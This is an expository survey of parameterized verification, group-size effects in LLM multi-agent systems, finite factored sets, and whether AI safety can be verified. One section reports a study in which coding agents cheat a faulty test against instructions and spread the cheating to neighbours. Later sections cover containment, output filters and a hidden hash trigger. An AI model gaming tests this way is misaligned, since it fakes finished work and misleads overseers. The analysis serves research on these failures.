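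| Shared memory without locks | Nobody | No | Lowest in Esparza's ranking |

With broadcast, an agent can become leader by announcing itself, because all the others hear it and give way. With locks, the first agent to get the lock can record that there is now a leader. When agents only meet in pairs, others can always make the same move just afterwards, so no agent can be sure it is the only leader.

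When agents meet in pairs and have no leader, testing two group sizes can sometimes show whether all the agents can finish a task in every large group. Horn and Sangnier (2020), in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, prove that if it is possible for all the agents to finish in groups of n and n + 1, it is possible in every group of n² or more, because a large group can split into subgroups of those two sizes. For example, if three agents can finish and so can four, then 13 can split into three groups of three and one of four. Testing one size is not enough, because if agents can finish only by pairing off, they can all finish only when their number is even.

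*Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols Is Easy* (Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin, 2020) shows that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether all sufficiently large groups can finish. If the group starts with a leader, the splitting argument fails because only one part can contain the leader. Horn and Sangnier show that the time needed to decide the problem then grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

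A small change to the agents can make the verification problem undecidable. Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues report in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification* that agents passing a blank token around a ring have cutoffs between 2 and 5, whatever program they run. If the token can carry a value, the problem becomes undecidable, and Jaber and colleagues note that two possible values are enough. When some moves require at least one other agent to be in a certain state, Q + 2 is a cutoff for agents with Q states each. If agents also have moves that require all the other agents to be in certain states, the problem is again undecidable.

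Many practical systems avoid these difficulties. Jaber and colleagues give conditions under which small cutoffs exist, and an algorithm can check these conditions in polynomial time. Roughly, an agent must be able to reach the bad state without needing other agents to be in particular states, which isn't true in the courier example. Seven applications met the conditions, including a lock service, a smoke-detector network and a landing protocol for small aircraft. Their cutoffs were between 2 and 5, and checking each took at most 17 seconds. Without cutoffs, no check with more than nine agents finished within half an hour.

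### Groups of language models

Language-model agents often have the features that make cutoffs hard to find, such as names, a leading agent and files that everyone reads. They also have so many states, one for every text that fits in the context window, that a cutoff of Q + 2 would be useless. Because they choose words at random, it is usually more useful to know how often they do something than whether they ever could. Experimenters therefore measure behaviour with particular numbers of agents.

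A result found in a small group can reverse as the group grows. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which randomly paired agents each choose one of two words and score points if they match. When the words were "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", so a test with five agents would miss the reversal. For another model and pair of words, group size still affected the odds of settling on a given word at around 10,000 agents. Above some size, which varied with the model and the words, groups that reached agreement always chose the same word.

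Flint and colleagues could study such large groups because their agents remember only a few recent rounds. They recorded the model's choice probabilities for every possible memory, then ran the simulations with those probabilities instead of the model. They also derived equations for an infinite population, which agree with the large simulations. This result is close to a cutoff, but the thresholds come from simulations of particular models and words.

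Larger groups can also fail where smaller ones succeed. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) reports that groups of language models can agree on an opinion up to some critical size, beyond which agreement becomes exponentially unlikely. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) cites a critical size of about 50 for Llama-3-70B and about 1,000 or more for stronger models. It argues that agreement depends on how strongly each agent follows the majority, and that a critical size exists only if this strength falls below a threshold as the group grows. A cutoff proof assumes that agents follow the same rule at every group size, which isn't true of these agents.

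*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads among agents that write code. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program fails, and instructions not to write code just to pass it. In the largest experiment, each of 256 agents saw the latest code from six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On one problem, the share of the other 191 agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On another problem, agents cheated in none of their 3,055 submissions.

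Across the networks, agents cheated 44% of the time if they had a cheating neighbour and 2% if they didn't. But copying the planted cheater can't explain most of the initial 11%, because that is about 21 agents per network and only six of them could have been its neighbours. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none cheated when they couldn't see any teammates' work. This suggests that seeing honest teammates fail also leads some agents to cheat.

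An apparent effect of group size may have another cause. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence, given only to the teams, saying that the system would accept any program that passed the tests the agents could see. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that did not receive it. In another comparison, almost no agents cheated in teams of 7 (0 of 155) or 256 (2 of 159) when they had no teammates' work to look at.

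Team size can still matter because a rare first cheat is more likely in a larger team. Suppose each agent independently has a 1% chance of cheating unprompted. The chance that at least one does is about 7% in a team of seven and 92% in a team of 256. In Vaid's smaller teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat. If every agent reads the same record, a team of seven would usually look honest, while cheating would usually become widespread in a team of 256. The outcome also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and never copied it.

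Vaid's figures for networks of 256 agents have no proved cutoff, so they don't establish what would happen with 10,000. But some of them may transfer if each agent still sees only six others. In half of the network designs, the agents formed a regular grid. After four rounds, an agent's choice can depend only on the 60 agents within four links of it. In a grid of a million agents, an agent with the same instructions and the same planted agents nearby would therefore have the same chance of cheating in those rounds. With randomly placed links, four links can lead to nearly all of the 256 agents, so a larger network could behave differently within the same four rounds.

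## Causal order in finite and infinite factored sets

If independent sources of chance determine everything in a model, one can order its variables by which sources each depends on. This always works with finitely many sources, but with infinitely many, some variables have no smallest set of sources that determines them, so this comparison fails for them.

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) developed factored sets as an alternative to Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, in which arrows connect variables that a researcher has already chosen. Pearl's methods can often infer the direction of the arrows from statistics, but they work badly when some variables are functions of others. Garrabrant starts with only a set of possible worlds and treats every way of sorting them into groups as a variable.

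### Two coins and their exclusive-or

Two coins, A and B, have four possible outcomes: HH, HT, TH and TT. The variable "how A landed" splits these outcomes into {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}. The variable "whether the coins differ", which is their exclusive-or, splits them into {HT, TH} and {HH, TT}.

A factorisation is a set of variables, called factors, each with at least two values, such that choosing one value for each always picks out exactly one world. A and B form a factorisation of the four worlds. So do A and "whether they differ", since together they determine how B landed. Multiplying together the number of values each factor has gives the number of worlds. Seven is prime, so seven worlds have only the trivial factorisation, with a single seven-valued factor, while eight worlds have 1,681 factorisations.

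The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. With the two coins as factors, A's history is {A}, B's is {B}, and the history of "whether they differ" is {A, B}. One variable is before another if its history is a subset of the other's, and strictly before if it is a proper subset. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. So each coin is strictly before "whether they differ", and the coins are orthogonal.

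"Before" here depends on the factorisation, not on clock time. If the factors were A and whether A and B differ, B's history would contain both factors, so B would come after A. Statistics can sometimes show which order is right.

### Inferring order from statistics

Suppose someone presses a button 30% of the time, and a sensor that reports whether they did is wrong 20% of the time. We see only these probabilities:

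| Button | Sensor reading | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed | "Pressed" | 0.24 |
| Pressed | "Not pressed" | 0.06 |
| Not pressed | "Pressed" | 0.14 |
| Not pressed | "Not pressed" | 0.56 |

The button and the reading are correlated, which doesn't by itself show which came first. But consider a third variable, whether the two disagree. They disagree 20% of the time whether or not anyone pressed the button, so disagreement is independent of the button. It isn't independent of the reading, since they disagree 37% of the time when the reading is "pressed" and 10% when it is "not pressed". Garrabrant gives an argument for two bits that also applies here:

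1. The reading and the disagreement together determine the button. The button's history therefore lies within their combined histories.
2. The button and the disagreement are independent, so we take their histories to have nothing in common. The button's history therefore lies within the reading's.
3. By the same argument with the button and the disagreement swapped, the disagreement's history also lies within the reading's. It contains at least one factor, because the disagreement varies, and that factor isn't in the button's history. The button is therefore strictly before the reading.

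The conclusion holds in every finite factored set that fits the data, including those with hidden factors.

Step 2 assumes that the independence isn't a coincidence. If people pressed the button half the time and the sensor were wrong half the time, all four worlds would be equally likely and any two of the three variables would be independent. No factored set could then fit, because the disagreement's history would have to lie within the combined histories of the button and the reading but share nothing with either. Garrabrant lists this case as an unsolved difficulty.

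He also left open whether an algorithm can always tell if a given order follows from a given list of independences. Checking every factored set up to some size would be enough if there were a computable limit on the size needed. First-order sentences have no such computable limit.

### The fundamental theorem

A product distribution assigns probabilities to the values of each factor and makes the factors independent. By the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets, two variables are orthogonal if and only if they are independent under every product distribution.

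Independence under a single distribution doesn't show that two variables have disjoint histories. Suppose independent coins A and B land heads with probabilities a and b. The probability that A lands heads and the coins match, minus the product of the probabilities of those two events, is a(1 − a)(2b − 1). If B is fair, this difference is zero, so the events are independent even though A is in both histories. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the difference is 0.05, so they are dependent.

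One half of the theorem is easy, because variables that depend on separate sets of independent factors are independent. To prove the other half, Garrabrant treats the probabilities as unknowns and, for the moment, doesn't require them to add up to 1. Write a and a′ for heads and tails on A, and b and b′ for B. Every event then has a polynomial:

- "anything at all" has (a + a′)(b + b′)
- "A lands heads" has a(b + b′)
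- "the coins match" has ab + a′b′
- "A lands heads and the coins match" has ab

If A and "whether they differ" were independent under every product distribution, then a(b + b′)(ab + a′b′) would equal ab(a + a′)(b + b′) for all positive values. The two polynomials would then be identical. Polynomials factor into irreducible ones in only one way, much as whole numbers factor into primes, so a + a′ would have to divide one of the factors on the left, but it divides none of them.

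In general, each factor contributes a sum like a + a′. If X and Y are independent under every product distribution, this sum must divide either the polynomials for all of X's values or those for all of Y's. It divides all of X's only if X doesn't depend on that factor, and the same holds for Y. So no factor can be in both histories.

The theorem also covers independence given some condition. The history must then meet an extra requirement. If we combine the history's factors from one world that meets the condition with the remaining factors from another, the result must also meet the condition. Suppose the condition is that the coins match. Combining A from HH with B from TT gives HT, where they don't match, so {A} isn't enough and A's history becomes {A, B}. B's history is also {A, B}, so the coins are no longer orthogonal, as we should expect, because each coin's result now determines the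 other's.

The proof uses finiteness to write the probability of every event as a finite sum of finite products. Even the definition of history depends on finiteness, because it requires a smallest set of factors to exist.

To see why X has a history, suppose that C and D are sets of factors and each determines X. Take two worlds, s and t, that agree on every factor C and D share. Build a third world that agrees with s on the factors in D and with t on all the others. This world agrees with s on D and with t on C, so X has the same value in all three worlds. The factors C and D share are therefore enough to determine X. Finitely many factors have finitely many subsets, so we can intersect all the sets that determine X, one at a time, and the result still determines X and is the history.

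### Endless coin flips

Now suppose there is a separate coin flip for each of the steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the variable is whether infinitely many of them land heads. The first ten flips don't affect the answer, so the flips from step 11 onwards determine it, as do the flips from any later step onwards. No flip is in all of these sets, so their intersection is empty, and an empty set of factors can determine only a variable that never changes. "Infinitely many heads" therefore has no smallest determining set, and so no history. The argument for C and D still works for any finite number of sets, but here we would have to apply it infinitely often.

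The fundamental theorem can fail even when histories exist. The events "every flip lands heads" and "every flip lands tails" each depend on every flip, so they aren't orthogonal. With ten fair coins, each event has probability 1/1,024 and they can't both happen, so they are dependent. With infinitely many independent flips, however, at least one of the two events has probability zero, because the first can have positive probability only if the chance of heads approaches 1 along the sequence, and the second only if it approaches 0. An event with probability zero is independent of every event, so the two are independent under every product distribution.

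Garrabrant considers three ways to extend the definitions.

Under the first definition, two variables are orthogonal if separate sets of factors determine them, whether or not there are smallest such sets. One variable is then before another if everything orthogonal to the second is orthogonal to the first. No single coin flip is before "infinitely many heads", because each flip is orthogonal to that variable but not to itself. The flips after it are enough to determine whether there are infinitely many heads.

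The second defines the history as the intersection of all the determining sets. "Infinitely many heads" then has an empty history, so it comes before every flip and is orthogonal to itself. Kolmogorov's zero–one law makes this less absurd, because it implies that an event that no finite number of independent flips can affect has probability 0 or 1. Given the coins' biases, the answer is therefore almost surely settled in advance. The probability of infinitely many heads is 1 if the chances of heads have an infinite sum, and 0 if the sum is finite.

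Under the third definition, two variables are orthogonal if they are orthogonal for some way of merging the factors into finitely many groups. Garrabrant was most hopeful about this definition because he expected it to keep the usual rules for combining independences.

### What later work recovers

The number of factors matters more than the number of worlds. If there are finitely many factors, every variable has a history, even if each factor has infinitely many values. Garrabrant conjectured that the fundamental theorem would also hold in this case. Diffractor (2021), in *Countably Factored Spaces*, reports that Daniel Filan proved it for countably many worlds. Mayer (2023), in *The Fundamental Theorem for Measurable Factor Spaces*, proved a general version for finitely many factors, which requires only that the events can be assigned probabilities.

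Diffractor allows countably infinitely many factors but restricts the variables. Two sequences of coin flips are close if they agree for a long time before they first differ. If a variable has the same value on sequences that get ever closer to a limit, it must also have that value at the limit. The variable "whether there are infinitely many heads" fails this test. The sequences "n heads, then tails forever" all have finitely many heads, but as n grows they approach the sequence with nothing but heads.

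With this restriction and a general one on the space of worlds, histories exist again. Suppose that ever smaller sets of factors, C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, all determine X. For any two worlds s and t, let the nth world in a sequence agree with s on Cₙ and with t on all other factors. X has the same value in each of these worlds as in s. The sequence approaches the world that agrees with s on the factors common to every Cₙ and with t on the rest, so by the restriction X has that value there too. The common factors therefore determine X.

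The test is very restrictive. For coin flips, a yes-or-no question passes only if a fixed, finite number of flips always answers it. If heads means a disaster, "is there a disaster in the first 1,000 steps?" passes, but "is there ever a disaster?" doesn't. Oddly, "when is the first disaster, if ever?" passes, as long as "never" counts as the limit of later and later dates. A discounted sum of bounded rewards also passes, because distant steps hardly affect it.

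Diffractor proved that orthogonal variables of this kind are independent under every product distribution, and thought the converse plausible but left it open. The proof of the converse for finite factored sets uses polynomials, which become uncountable sums of infinite products in the infinite case, so that proof no longer works.

Mayer's *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) allows any number of factors and restricts the distributions instead. It fixes a reference distribution and ignores events that have probability zero under it. Every variable then has a history that is unique up to such events, and both halves of the fundamental theorem hold for the product distributions that have exactly the same probability-zero events as the reference distribution.

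For finitely many coins, that covers every set of biases strictly between 0 and 1, but for infinitely many it covers far fewer. For example, a reference distribution in which every coin is fair excludes the distribution in which every coin has a 51% chance of heads. The long-run share of heads is almost surely 50% under the first and 51% under the second, so the two distributions assign probability zero to different events.

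Histories now depend on the reference distribution. For example, suppose each step has an independent chance of disaster. If the chance is always 1%, the claim "there is never a disaster" is almost surely false and has an empty history. If the chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the claim has positive probability, as in the section on permanent risk, and its history contains every step.

### Order in an agent's world model

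An agent's picture of the world contains many variables that are functions of one another, and some of them seem to form loops. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, gives the example of a chess player whose move depends on a guess about the opponent's reply, which depends on the move. Garrabrant suggests separating the agent's model of a decision's effects from the effects themselves, so that the model can come before the decision and the effects after it.

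Garrabrant also uses orthogonality to define when an agent observes a fact. The agent's choice must be orthogonal to the fact, and if the fact is false, the choice must be orthogonal to everything the agent cares about. The agent can then safely act as if the fact were true. In the counterfactual mugging thought experiment, someone flips a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they pay the agent only if they predict the agent would have paid on tails. The agent doesn't observe tails in this sense, because its choice affects what it gets on heads.

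These definitions work for an agent with finitely many decisions. If an agent acts forever and each step is a separate factor, then "it recharges infinitely often" and "its long-run average reward is positive" are like "infinitely many heads". Depending on the definition, they either don't come after any single action or come before every action. A modeller can avoid this by treating the agent's whole policy as one factor and all the randomness in its environment as another. With only two factors, both variables have histories again, and the model can represent them as depending on the policy. But it no longer represents the order of individual actions, which was part of what Garrabrant hoped to gain from infinite factored sets, since he wanted them to describe continuous time.

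Some inferences about order don't require smallest sets. In the button example, suppose that separate sets of factors determine the button and the disagreement, and let F be any set of factors that determines the sensor reading. The button is determined by F together with the disagreement's factors, and also by its own factors. By the argument for C and D, the intersection of these two sets also determines the button. This intersection lies within F because the button and the disagreement share no factors. Any set of factors that determines the reading therefore also determines the button, even when there are infinitely many factors.

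Inferring separate factors from data is harder to justify. In an infinite sequence of coin flips, "every flip lands heads" and "every flip lands tails" are independent under every product distribution, yet they depend on the same flips. With infinitely many factors, independence is evidence of separate causes only under restrictions such as Mayer's, and then only up to events of probability zero.

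## Whether an AI system's safety can be verified

No algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program is safe. People can still prove that particular programs are safe. If a machine's memory has a fixed limit, an algorithm can in principle check any program that runs on it, though the check may take too long to be useful.

### From the halting problem to safety

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Suppose a program H always decided this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then loops forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "never stops". H's output about D would be wrong either way, so H can't exist.

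Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1951 to almost every question about what programs do. A property is semantic if it depends only on a program's outputs for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. The theorem covers "never leaks customer data" but not "has fewer than 100 lines", which isn't semantic because programs of different lengths can behave identically.

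For the data leak, the proof is short. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever leaks data. For any program M and input w, write a new program that does the following:

1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
2. Leak the data.

Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it leaks data. Given a machine M and an input w, we could write a new program that first simulates M on w and then leaks data. The new program leaks data if and only if M stops on w, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The same proof works for other properties with a different second step.

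Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this construction with "harm humans" as the second step. They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program that a computer can run. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a machine, meaning stop it whenever it would do harm and otherwise let it act. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways.

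The conclusion about containment depends on requiring the controller to allow every harmless action. A controller that always stopped the machine would prevent all harm. One that ran each program for at most a minute, with no network connection, would permit some useful work. Neither would have to solve the halting problem, because each is allowed to block harmless actions.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods with a small error rate can help. They reject formal verification, in which people prove mathematically that a program meets a specification, because it works only for restricted kinds of program. They think such restrictions would make a machine useless for problems like epidemics and climate change.

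### Every program or one program

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program. Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that it doesn't prevent anyone from settling whether a particular program is safe. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that answers "no" to everything never leaks data.

Fox also points out that Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties that depend on how a program works, such as its running time. Intelligence may be such a property, since people might not call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year to answer each question. Fox therefore rejects Alfonseca and colleagues' use of the theorem to show that no algorithm can recognise intelligence. But a property that the theorem doesn't cover may still be undecidable.

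### The reply from finiteness

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts the theorem but argues that designers can avoid its consequences. An ordinary neural network does a fixed number of operations, so it always stops. If its input has L bits, a checker can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and have a "judge" program assess each output. The question is then decidable, though the check may take too long to be practical.

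The proof that the halting problem is undecidable fails for machines with finite memory because it requires the program D to run the checker H. A checker for all machines with up to 1,000 bits of memory may need more than 1,000 bits. None of the machines it checks could then run it, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

Verifying a computer can require only modest extra memory, although Melo and colleagues infer that it takes a much larger computer, which in turn takes a larger one to verify. A deterministic machine with n bits of memory and no further input has 2ⁿ states, so it visits every state it will ever reach within 2ⁿ steps. A checker can simulate all those steps with n bits for the machine's memory, n for a step counter and a little working space, but the number of steps doubles with each bit added to the machine's memory.

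One proposal is to build systems from parts proven to have the desired property, instead of checking arbitrary systems for it. The designer combines the parts only in ways that preserve the property. This works well for halting, because a finite stack of layers halts if every layer does. Other properties may be lost when parts are combined. For example, a system can reveal a whole password even though no single component does, if one component reveals the first half and another reveals the second.

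A filter is often easier to prove safe than a network. In another of Melo and colleagues' designs, the judge assesses each output before release, and the system replaces any output that fails with a fixed acceptable one. The system's output then always satisfies the judge, however the network behaves. The main practical difficulty, according to Melo and colleagues, is writing a judge that recognises harm. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites work by Ball and colleagues that identifies settings where filtering outputs is computationally intractable.

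Loops can remove the guarantee that an agent will halt. For example, an agent that keeps calling a language model until the model's output indicates that the task is finished may never stop. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), the published version of their paper, Melo and colleagues propose a step counter that forces the agent to stop. They add that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable.

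An algorithm can decide whether a program is safe if the number of steps has a fixed limit, but not if the designer knows only that the program will stop eventually. Take any program M and write another that reads an input of length n and runs M for n steps. If M has stopped by then, the new program leaks data; otherwise it stops harmlessly. The new program always stops, but it is safe on every input if and only if M never stops. Since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary M ever stops, none can decide safety for all programs that always stop. With a fixed limit of a million steps, a program can read at most a million symbols, which leaves finitely many cases to check.

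Melo and colleagues also stress that a decidable question can have an unwelcome answer. A system that always halts may still be misaligned.

### Checking all finite machines

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that the problem remains for finite systems in another form. An algorithm can check one fixed finite system, though this may take impossibly long. But an AI that modifies itself might end up in any finite configuration, so Gumbau Mezquita argues that a guarantee has to cover all of them. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

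Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's theorem, rules out a general method, in this case one that works for all first-order sentences. A designer's particular safety claim about one system may well still have a proof. If the system's rules and the negation of the claim can be written in one of the fragments described earlier, such as two-variable logic, checking all structures up to a known size determines whether the claim holds. For some systems of many agents, a cutoff similarly makes it enough to check cases up to a fixed number of agents.

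A fixed limit on hardware also restores decidability, because a system that can never have more than, say, a trillion bits of memory has finitely many possible configurations. Gumbau Mezquita's argument therefore depends on hardware having no fixed limit. The limit may help little in practice, since nobody could check that many configurations one by one.

Even with no limit on their size, searching through ever larger configurations will eventually show that a false first-order safety claim is false, but the search never ends if the claim is true.

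### Soundness, completeness and tractability

Gumbau Mezquita combines the two cases into a trilemma, and claims that no general verification method can be sound, complete and tractable. A method is sound if it never approves an unsafe system, complete if it approves every safe one, and tractable if its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

No algorithm that always gives an answer can be both sound and complete for a guarantee over all finite hardware, however long it runs. Running time matters only when checking one finite system at a time. For that case, Gumbau Mezquita considers specifications in partial fixed-point logic, which adds unrestricted recursion to first-order logic. Checking these is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If P, the class of problems solvable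 in polynomial time, differs from PSPACE, no polynomial-time method for this check can be both sound and complete.

Gumbau Mezquita also states that if P differs from PSPACE, some specifications have no sub-exponential method. This doesn't follow, because many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. For a problem of size n = 300, a method that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs about 2 × 10²⁰, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The first running time grows faster than any polynomial but is still sub-exponential, so ruling out such methods requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ PSPACE.

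Hardness results of this kind describe how the required computation grows as the problems in a family get larger. Gumbau Mezquita illustrates intractability with chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions on the usual 8 × 8 board. But the hardness theorem for chess covers boards of every size, so it gives no minimum amount of computation for the usual one. Showing that a particular AI system is hard to check would likewise take a separate argument.

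A designer can have any two of the three properties for finite systems by giving up the other.

| Property given up | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Test a sample of inputs and approve the system if it passes | Approves some unsafe systems |
| Completeness | Run only actions that come with a short proof of safety | Blocks some safe actions |
| Tractability | Check every state the system can reach | May take too long to finish |

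Programmers routinely give up completeness. Many programming languages, for example, reject any program whose data types the compiler can't check, including some that would have run without errors. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as sacrifices that no designer can avoid. The sacrifice may be small for someone who can choose what to build, since they need only one useful system with a proof, but it is larger for someone who has to assess a system that other people built without verification in mind.

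The trilemma also depends on the language of the specification. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that general alignment specifications need partial fixed-point logic or something stronger, but "the system never reaches a bad state" can be expressed in a weaker logic. An algorithm can check it by marking every state reachable from the initial state. This takes time polynomial in the number of states, though that number can be enormous.

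### A machine with 300 bits of memory

A memory of 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters of text, has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible states. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ states per second would take about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years to check them all. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting a system to about 2⁸⁰ possibilities, which the same computer could check in two weeks. They contrast this with the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states of a machine with a million bits.

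Symbolic methods use formulas to describe whole sets of states instead of listing each one. Suppose the machine's memory is a row of 300 switches, all off at first. At each step it flips any two of them, and the bad state is the one where only the first switch is on. The machine can reach about 10⁹⁰ states, but all of them have an even number of switches on, so the bad state isn't among them. Similarly, the agent in an earlier example, moving two places at a time from 0, could reach only even positions and so never reached position 7.

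Software can represent this set of states as a decision diagram, a flow chart that checks the switches one at a time. The chart needs one box for the first switch and two for each of the others, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far", so 599 boxes represent 10⁹⁰ states.

Suppose a program uses a cryptographic hash function to scramble a 300-bit input into a 512-bit number, and does harm if the result equals a number stored in its code. If the programmer produced the stored number by scrambling a secret input, that input triggers the harm, but if the programmer chose the number at random, the chance that any input triggers the harm is only about 1 in 2²¹². Cryptographers design hash functions so that no method of finding a matching input is much faster than trying inputs one at a time. A checker that could read every line of the code therefore still couldn't tell which kind of program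 it had.

The switches and the hash program both have a huge but finite number of cases. Symbolic methods succeed with the switches because the safety claim depends on a simple pattern that every step preserves. A designer can choose components with such patterns and avoid ones that scramble information.

Neural networks fall between these extremes, and whether an algorithm can check them at all depends on which parts of the problem are finite. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* examines transformer encoders, networks that read a text and here accept or reject it. The problem is to determine whether any input makes a given encoder return a chosen answer, which is a safety question if that answer stands for "harmful". The table combines results from *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) and Großmann's summary of the field.

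| System and question | Is the question decidable? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple properties of a ReLU network, a basic kind of network with a fixed number of inputs | Yes | NP-complete |
| Whether some input up to a fixed length makes a transformer encoder give a chosen answer | Yes | High |
| The same question for inputs of any length, with fixed-width arithmetic and position codes that repeat | Yes | Potentially high |
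| Whether two transformers always agree, if each attention step selects a single position | Yes | Exponential memory in the worst case |
| Properties of softmax transformers, the usual kind, if their precision is finite but has no fixed limit | No | No algorithm |

Deployed language models have fixed precision and a maximum input length, so the last row doesn't apply to them. Checking them could still take an impractical amount of computation. Großmann notes that worst-case hardness results don't show that every restricted system is hard to check. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* challenges researchers to use symbolic methods on transformers in practice.

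### When the system rewrites itself

Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to AI systems that modify themselves. Suppose an update rule turns any program into a next version whose behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour. Whether the two versions have the same safety status (both safe or both unsafe) is then a semantic property of the current program. If this property is also non-trivial, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for all programs.

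From this, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know that a program is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. The paper's example contradicts this. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update removes every answer except the one for input 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. Whether the two versions are both safe or both unsafe is undecidable here only because no algorithm can decide whether the current program is safe.

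The conclusion is true for some other update rules. For any program M, we can build a system that answers "yes" on input n if M stops within n steps, and "no" otherwise. We know this system is safe because both answers are harmless. If an update replaces the answer "yes" with a command to leak data, the updated system is safe if and only if M never stops, so no algorithm can predict its safety for every M.

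Gumbau Mezquita also claims that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. A heating controller is a counterexample. Suppose it rewrites its own scheduling program every night, but a fixed final step raises any setting below 15 degrees to 15 and lowers any setting above 25 to 25. If the program hasn't chosen a setting within a second, the final step picks 20. The controller may behave differently every day forever, but a short proof shows that its setting always stays within the safe range of 15 to 25 degrees.

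The proof requires that the updates can't alter or bypass the final step. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting updates can avoid the theorem, but regards this as giving up some capacity for self-improvement. The controller loses little, since it can still improve its scheduling without limit. An AI system that acts through many channels is harder to restrict, because every channel needs a filter and someone has to specify what each filter should block.

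Testing gives a weaker guarantee for a changing system. Gumbau Mezquita considers schemes that test a finite, predetermined list of inputs at each stage and approve the system if it passes them all. For every such scheme, some evolving system passes every test but is unsafe at every stage, because it behaves well on the inputs in the current list and badly on all others. Random tests would quickly expose this system, but they could miss one that misbehaves only on a single rare trigger. The result doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the code, and reading the code is how we know that the heating controller is safe.

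Gumbau Mezquita then considers having one AI supervise another. The argument is that a supervisor able to audit a general, self-modifying AI must be one itself, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be a short program that never changes, even if the AI that writes the proofs is far more capable. It would be incomplete, since it would reject safe updates that came without a proof. (Whether an agent can trust all the proofs of a successor that reasons as it does is a separate problem.)

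Checking also takes time, and a system that keeps running after an update acts unchecked until the check finishes. A designer can prevent this by pausing the system or running the previous version in the meantime.

### What each side has established

Alfonseca and colleagues and Gumbau Mezquita are right that no general method can verify safety for all programs, or for all first-order specifications over finite hardware of every size, but a particular AI system may still be verifiable. Melo and colleagues are right that fixed limits make verification possible in principle, and that designers can build some systems with a proof of safety. Verifying a large language model may still be impractical, since its developers train it instead of assembling it from proven parts. For such a model, a proof is more realistic for the limits and filters around the network than for the network itself, and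 it would cover only the harms that those filters can recognise.
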